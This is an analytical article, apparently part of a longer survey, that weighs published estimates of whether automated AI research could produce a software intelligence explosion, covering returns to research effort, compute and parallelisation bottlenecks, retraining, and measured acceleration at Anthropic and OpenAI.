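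Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing spending since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing spending about 3.7-fold, and training efficiency roughly threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, r is about 0.96. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a similar r of 1.07 for efficiency.

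### Forethought's estimate of 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust the computer-vision figure of 1.4 for the conditions of an actual software intelligence explosion. The research organisation Forethought published their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
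| Doubled | Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45% | Improvements after training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Cut by seven sixteenths | Researchers get no larger hardware to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| Reduced by 0.5 | The easiest improvements are gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Their central assumptions are a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a share of one half for cognitive labour. The ratio λ/β is therefore 2.4, and multiplying it by cognitive labour's share gives 1.2. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The value of 1.2 is not quite comparable with the others, because it already allows for computing's share of research input.

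The adjustments affect the estimate of r more than the data do. They raise r almost threefold and then cut it by more than two thirds, and several are largely guesses. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the rest of the method unchanged, using 1.7 lowers the final estimate to about 1.0, right at the threshold, while using 2.5 raises it to 1.5.

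### How big and how fast an explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden use these values to forecast what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. They start from AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggest that this would speed up software progress 10- to 28-fold. Less capable AI would probably have found the easiest improvements already, so they choose a lower median speed-up of 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32. They also assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

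| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing, so with fixed hardware, software would have to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI. Allowing for the time needed to train each new model hardly changes the results.

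Most of the speed in these forecasts comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. With r at exactly one, an eightfold jump would neither grow nor fade, so it would produce eight years of software progress in one year. That counts as four years of AI progress overall, which already exceeds the three-year mark.

The feedback loop adds little in the central case. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. With every parameter at its median, r drops below one after about eight doublings, when progress is only about a sixth faster than just after the jump. Progress then slows, and the first year brings a little over three years of AI progress, less than if r had stayed at one throughout. A dramatic explosion requires a larger jump, a much higher r or very distant limits. The 60% forecast therefore depends mainly on full automation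 making research much faster, and only the 20% forecast depends heavily on further acceleration.

They also put the chance that progress would accelerate at all, at least initially, at about 60%. This is almost exactly the share of their assumed range for r that lies above one on a logarithmic scale, so it follows from their judgement about r and isn't separate evidence. Forethought earlier put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%. It gave about 65% for a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI and robots build them too, though both of these loops have to wait for factories to produce the chips.

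### Why the estimates are fragile

Even the best data are thin. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains software progress significantly better than assuming research effort has no effect. Estimates of r can also differ substantially between two ways of modelling random noise that look almost identical.

Nobody knows exactly whose research to count, either. Language models commonly use residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network that owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers therefore misses some of the research behind these models, but counting every computer vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. In a young field, a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing, which lowers the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research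 would raise their estimate of r for OpenAI, since universities have expanded more slowly than AI companies.

Growth in computing power probably biases r in the opposite direction. AI researchers have had rapidly increasing amounts of computing power, which may account for some of the progress credited to them. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. During a software intelligence explosion, the amount of hardware would stop growing, so it would no longer add to progress in this way.

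The two groups' main quantitative disagreement is over how much to correct for this. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing accounts for two thirds of research input and researchers can partly substitute for it, only a third of the measured r applies when hardware is fixed. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter at this step. Cutting it by two thirds instead would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5, making an explosion unlikely.

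Efficiency is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. If a model needs half as much computing to run, a company can run twice as many copies, as the derivation assumes. But the studies of AI research mostly measure training efficiency, which lets a company train a more capable model rather than run more copies of the same one. As Ho and Whitfill point out, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little. If research effort rises in proportion to A^c rather than to A, the condition for acceleration becomes c × r > 1. An r of 1.2 is then far too low if c is 0.5, but even the chess estimate of 0.83 is high enough if c is 2. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment amounts to setting c at 2, while Chan and colleagues assume c is 1 and call this "potentially questionable".

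The equation comes from studies of economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. If research effort could rise without limit, the equation would allow unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality some experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The equation also treats r as constant, but r must fall below one before software reaches its physical limits. Nobody knows whether that fall would come after a tenfold improvement or a billionfold one.

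These weaknesses do not cancel out neatly, and better statistics on the same records are unlikely to settle the question. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group improves its software. For now, the estimates are good evidence that r is much higher for software than for the economy as a whole, where it is about 0.3, but they are too weak to show whether r for software is above or below one.

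### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an explosion is much weaker than this. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. David Chalmers, whose proportionality thesis fills the gap in Good's argument, imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that growth would then accelerate for long enough to produce such a machine.

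Thorstad first argues that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers provides very little. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, but that this was enough for him to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without inventing anything similar.

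Thorstad is equally unpersuaded by Nick Bostrom, who describes the rate at which intelligence improves as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. Bostrom suggests, for example, that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to refine. Thorstad agrees that the first refinements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue to superintelligence.

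These criticisms succeed against the original arguments. The newer estimates of r only partly address them, because they replace one anecdote with measurements but still cover a short period of progress. An r of 1.4 over the past decade does not show that r will stay above one while software improves another millionfold. But someone who gives an explosion a probability of 20% or 50% needs much less evidence than someone who considers it unquestionable.

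His second objection is that ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them. He argues that even mild diminishing returns would become severe over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but research effort also compounds over those rounds. With a λ of one and an r of 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency make each further percentage gain about 320 times as hard, while the AI workforce grows 1,024-fold, so progress ends up about three times as fast.

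Thorstad's main example, the 18-fold fall in research productivity in chip making, supports his opponents' case better than his own. Chips improved so much during those years that the same data imply an r of about 5. Diminishing returns alone cannot rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how they compare with the growth in research effort.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold in 50 years, and he doubts that the intelligence of computers rose as much.

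Ord has a good reply to the chess example. Ratings in chess and Go usually use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. But changing the scale does not show that a better AI model does proportionately more research, so Thorstad may still be right that c is well below one for gains in capability. His argument is weaker against gains in running efficiency, because twice as many copies of an able researcher provide twice as much research effort, however their intelligence is measured.

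Nobody disputes his fourth objection, that physical limits must eventually stop the process, but there is disagreement about how distant those limits are. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10^28 calculations to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they think AI's learning efficiency could improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it matches that of people. They add another four to ten for improvements unavailable to biological brains, such as learning from far more data than one lifetime can provide.

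They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork. The largest gain in training efficiency they found on record was about two orders of magnitude in three years, so even their lower figure, six orders of magnitude, is far larger than any gain they found. Thorstad's scepticism is most convincing here, because an explosion can last long only if its limits are distant, and the evidence that they are is little more than a list of ways in which brains fall short of an ideal learner.

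His remaining objection is that better software cannot speed up some parts of AI research. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. The derivation of r > 1 omits this limit because it lets research effort rise indefinitely with software efficiency. A tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary in any industry, but after that, better software would not make research any faster.

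## What could hold the loop back inside AI research

Thorstad's tenfold ceiling assumes that one tenth of AI research never gets any faster. AI might eventually take over part of that tenth and raise the ceiling, but other shortages could slow research first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback loop as a chain in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves algorithms faster. The strength of the loop is the product of the effects at each step. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 0.6%, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With staff and hardware fixed, progress accelerates only if that number is greater than β. Because the effects multiply, a shortage that weakens one step weakens the whole loop.

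### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The condition that r exceeds one applies once AI does all the work of AI research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI can do only some of the many complementary tasks that make up research. He objects to the common simplification that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

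If a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI that gets cheaper every month but can only ever do 90% of the tasks, it will move all its people to the remaining 10%, where each task gets ten times as much human attention as before. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, the company can do at most ten times as much research as its people could do alone. With Tadepalli's central assumption, an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the limit rises to about 370 times. Research effort still can't grow past that limit, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

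Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but never gets cheaper to run, the same computers must be spread across more work. Suppose they can do as much as 9,000 people. The company's total research effort can then never exceed that of 10,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. A fixed research effort cannot sustain even exponential growth when β is above zero.

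In general, let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour measured in the same units, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research effort R is subject to two limits:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Efficiency gains raise X, and capability gains raise α. The efficiency returns are r applied to X. The capability returns are the number of times the second limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Lasting acceleration requires both returns to exceed one. In the long run the smaller of the two determines the pace, so very fast progress in capability cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency, or the reverse.

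### How fast capability and efficiency have improved

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power for training. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans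 could do before. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would have given about 30%, and capability returns of about 1.4. Assuming that no task can make up for another has a similar effect, and the two changes together reduce the capability returns to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research, and an AI that can work for a long time may still choose poor research questions. But Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which would raise the capability returns to about 5 if nothing else changed.

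To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of draws from input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would give a different percentage. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, in which people did most of the research.

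Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, and the central estimate of its return is just above one. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The two conditions never held together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but they did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, and the table shows the returns that each implies on its own.

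| What improved | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train a language model of fixed quality | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train an image classifier of fixed quality | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

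Tadepalli gave the first estimate half the weight because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford. But that estimate comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period. The last estimate is much lower because most of the training gains in that study came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If Tadepalli had left out the last estimate, the efficiency returns would have been well above one.

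These conditions describe the long run, so research could still accelerate greatly for a time even if they were not met. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, while leading AI companies employ only thousands. Capability gains could therefore multiply research effort many times over before a shortage of computing power limited it, even if efficiency did not improve. The model also never reaches full automation. If AI could do every task, human labour would no longer be a limit, and only the efficiency condition would remain.

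### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments. If he had counted experimental computing power as a research input, the efficiency returns would have fallen to about 0.8. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, so when their number grows and the stock of chips does not, each can run fewer experiments.

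How much this matters depends on whether more thought can replace more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the condition for an explosion with fixed hardware, once AI can do everything human researchers do.

| Elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ is greater than β |
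| Exactly one | λ times labour's share of research input is greater than β |
| Below one | β is below zero |

The first condition is r > 1. The calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that cut r to a third of its measured value assumes an elasticity of exactly one. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

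Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour appears to replace computing easily.

That calculation treats every unit of computing as equally useful, however large the newest models are. But researchers may learn what works only from experiments close in size to those models. In that case, the useful input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing needed to train a frontier model. If the price of computing halves while frontier models use ten times as much of it, each of these experiments becomes five times as expensive.

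This reverses the interpretation of the same spending. The companies devoted a growing share of their research budgets to computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they were switching to the cheaper input, so the inputs are substitutes. If frontier experiments were getting more expensive, the companies were spending more on them because they had no alternative, so the inputs are complements. On this version, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

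More efficient algorithms would not automatically relieve this shortage. They reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the frontier model by the same proportion. A company that uses the freed compute to train a more capable model can still run only as many frontier experiments as before.

| Sample or method | Elasticity, counting computing | Elasticity, counting frontier experiments |
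|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The split between the two versions holds in most of these checks, but a different measure of computing prices lowers the first estimate to slightly below one. Even then, research could speed up a great deal before computing held it back.

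The frontier-experiment estimate has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their computing, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, in effect assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Their second calculation also controls for training computing, so prices can explain only how many people each company employed. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that experiments are irreplaceable. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

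How much the loop is held back inside AI research depends mainly on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at a much larger scale.

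Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt the most pessimistic view. Over the previous decade, frontier training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI computing, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it did not. But total computing and the number of researchers were also growing, so this evidence does not show how fast algorithms would improve with fixed hardware.

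The possible speed of software progress varies widely with how easily AI labour can substitute for computing power. Forethought calculates how fast it could get with unlimited AI labour and today's computing power, assuming the two inputs carry equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
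| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which, if it applied to AI research, would cap progress at five or six times its present speed. Forethought considers any cap below ten implausible for AI research, because unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all the software involved. It therefore expects an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The manufacturing data also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. These are good reasons not to rely on the manufacturing estimate, but they don't establish what the elasticity is in AI research. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver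 the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues warn that, on present trends, the internet will not produce new data fast enough after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of AI progress. Companies increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this approach well because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient. Feedback in biology is often slower and noisier. Narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, could therefore accelerate without the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, a distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw.

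### Work that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of researchers and chips, some steps have to wait for the results of others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. Similarly, more chips let a company do more training runs at once, but each run contains calculations that depend on earlier ones in the same run.

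Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or machines can use at one time. The standard idea production function has no such ceiling, even when λ is below one. Better tools raise the ceiling, such as software that divides a project among many AI agents and combines their results. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and records without years of training, although copies of one model tend to think alike.

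The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping.

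### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord looks at the time limit from another angle. The continuous equations behind r assume that each improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but a company has to finish building a better AI system before that system can help with its successor. Ord therefore models progress as a series of separate rounds. Round n takes a generation time T_n and adds a gain ΔA_n to the AI's ability. He proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

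- the sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite
- the sum ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

The first condition lets infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and the second ensures that their gains add up to unlimited progress. If generation times are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, they shrink towards zero but still add up to an infinite time, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If they are 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on, they add up to two years, and ability becomes infinite after two years even if each round adds only the same fixed amount.

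The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of this in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total, after which computing speed would be infinite.

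Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. With hardware's β of 0.2 and a λ of one, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before instead of half as long. This delays the singularity only from 4 years to 4.7. Manufacturing is a much bigger obstacle. Chip factories would still take time to build however fast the researchers worked, so the generation time would stop shrinking long before the fourth year ended.

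If every round requires a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, infinitely many rounds would take forever, so a singularity is impossible. Growth can still be superexponential. If ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in three-month units, ability reaches infinity after three months.

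Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity should be the default expectation. The dates at which software efficiency would become infinite in the continuous models therefore depend on the generation time shrinking to zero. Even without a singularity, a 1,806-fold improvement in AI in a year would be extraordinary, so Ord's conclusion does little to ease concerns about the speed of change.

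### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

Training a leading model from scratch takes about three months, and sometimes longer. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent one. In its central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, an AI company also has to halve its training time. That takes one more doubling of efficiency, used to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. The loop's pace therefore doubles after every six doublings of efficiency rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

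Retraining has a larger effect in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. The argument also assumes that companies can spread training over enough chips to finish it sooner, and that they shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought simulated a sudden start too, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in that model.

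| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining therefore makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The simulation still reaches infinity because it updates the AI continuously and sets no minimum length for a round. If it set one, Ord's theorem would rule out the singularity but not a period of acceleration before it.

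Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by prompting it better, training the finished model further or running it more cheaply. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far these methods can go, and Ord doubts that they could sustain an explosion by themselves. An AI might redesign the software around it in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of its ability, so the gains would soon run out. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

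Ord therefore thinks there is probably a minimum generation time. If each round multiplied ability by 1.5 and rounds shortened from a year to a month, annual growth would rise from 50% to about 130-fold. If rounds could get no shorter, growth would stay at that rate until AI approached some other limit. Measurements taken while growth was accelerating could not show where the acceleration would end, because that depends on how short a round can become. Ord suggests that AI companies measure and report their generation times.

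## How much automated research has sped up progress so far

Leading AI companies already use AI for much of their own research, so part of the feedback loop is running and measurable. The published figures describe four things: the share of research work that AI does, the time this saves, the amount of research a company produces, and the pace at which its AI improves. AI can do a very large share of the research work without making the company's AI improve much faster.

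### From automated work to faster progress

Suppose AI instantly does 26% of a company's research work and people do the rest as before. The same research then takes 74% as long, so the company works 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, duplication reduces the effect on software progress to 1.35^0.6, or about 1.2. If software accounts for half of AI progress and computing power keeps growing as before, AI as a whole improves only about 1.1 times as fast.

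The estimate of 1.35 is too low if AI also helps people with the work they still do, and too high if AI does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For example, a team whose AI adds 35% more analysis can truthfully report that AI does 26% of its work. But if the extra analysis is worth half as much per unit as the rest, the value of the team's output rises by only about 18%.

### What AI companies have measured

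Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They also report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the humans' total working time.

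The table shows how much faster the work would go if AI's share of each total replaced human work one for one and took no time.

| What the company counted | AI's share | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code, Anthropic | Over 80% | Over 5 times, for coding only |
| Working time, OpenAI | 76% | 4.1 times |
| Research work done autonomously, Anthropic | 26% | 1.35 times |

The first two rows are poor guides to research speed because someone still has to decide what the code should do, and an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. The third row comes closest to measuring research speed, though it depends on how Anthropic counts a unit of research work.

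OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) also estimates how often agents succeed, without human help, at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate across all research would probably be lower. But they also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the rise in the success rate may understate the improvement.

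Spending on agents has grown faster than their success rate. The median OpenAI researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in the November figures. This increase is evidence that researchers find agents useful, but spending is an input to research rather than a measure of progress. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that the computing power available for experiments had grown too. The company expects overall progress to lag behind all these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

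Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people judge such effects badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define what it means by such a speed-up. A researcher who writes four times as much code, one who finishes four times as many tasks, and one whose work is worth four times as much could all say that AI makes them four times more productive.

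### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

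The main published evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

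Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR may therefore have stronger grounds for its conclusion than the public evidence provides, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. These estimates support each other only weakly, since both rely on Anthropic's data. The number two matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold, and nothing in the idea production function changes at exactly that value. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section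 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Public models show a less dramatic speedup. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts it at about 3.6 months. If the pace of progress had doubled in October 2025, we would expect the doubling time to have fallen to nearly half. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two estimates use different tasks and an average over a long period can hide a recent change. But the drop from seven months to about 3.5 does show that the pace had already doubled once before AI was doing much AI research, so a doubling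 by itself is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the difference comes from Anthropic's unreleased models. The public releases alone fit a single upward step when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same pace before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes the line steeper and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An increase would be expected if progress were still accelerating, but this one is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

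### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

If AI is responsible for most of a doubling, it must be making researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better software is only one source of AI progress. If software and computing power contributed equally and only software sped up, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments.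 If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to speed up software progress two to three times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. She adds that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

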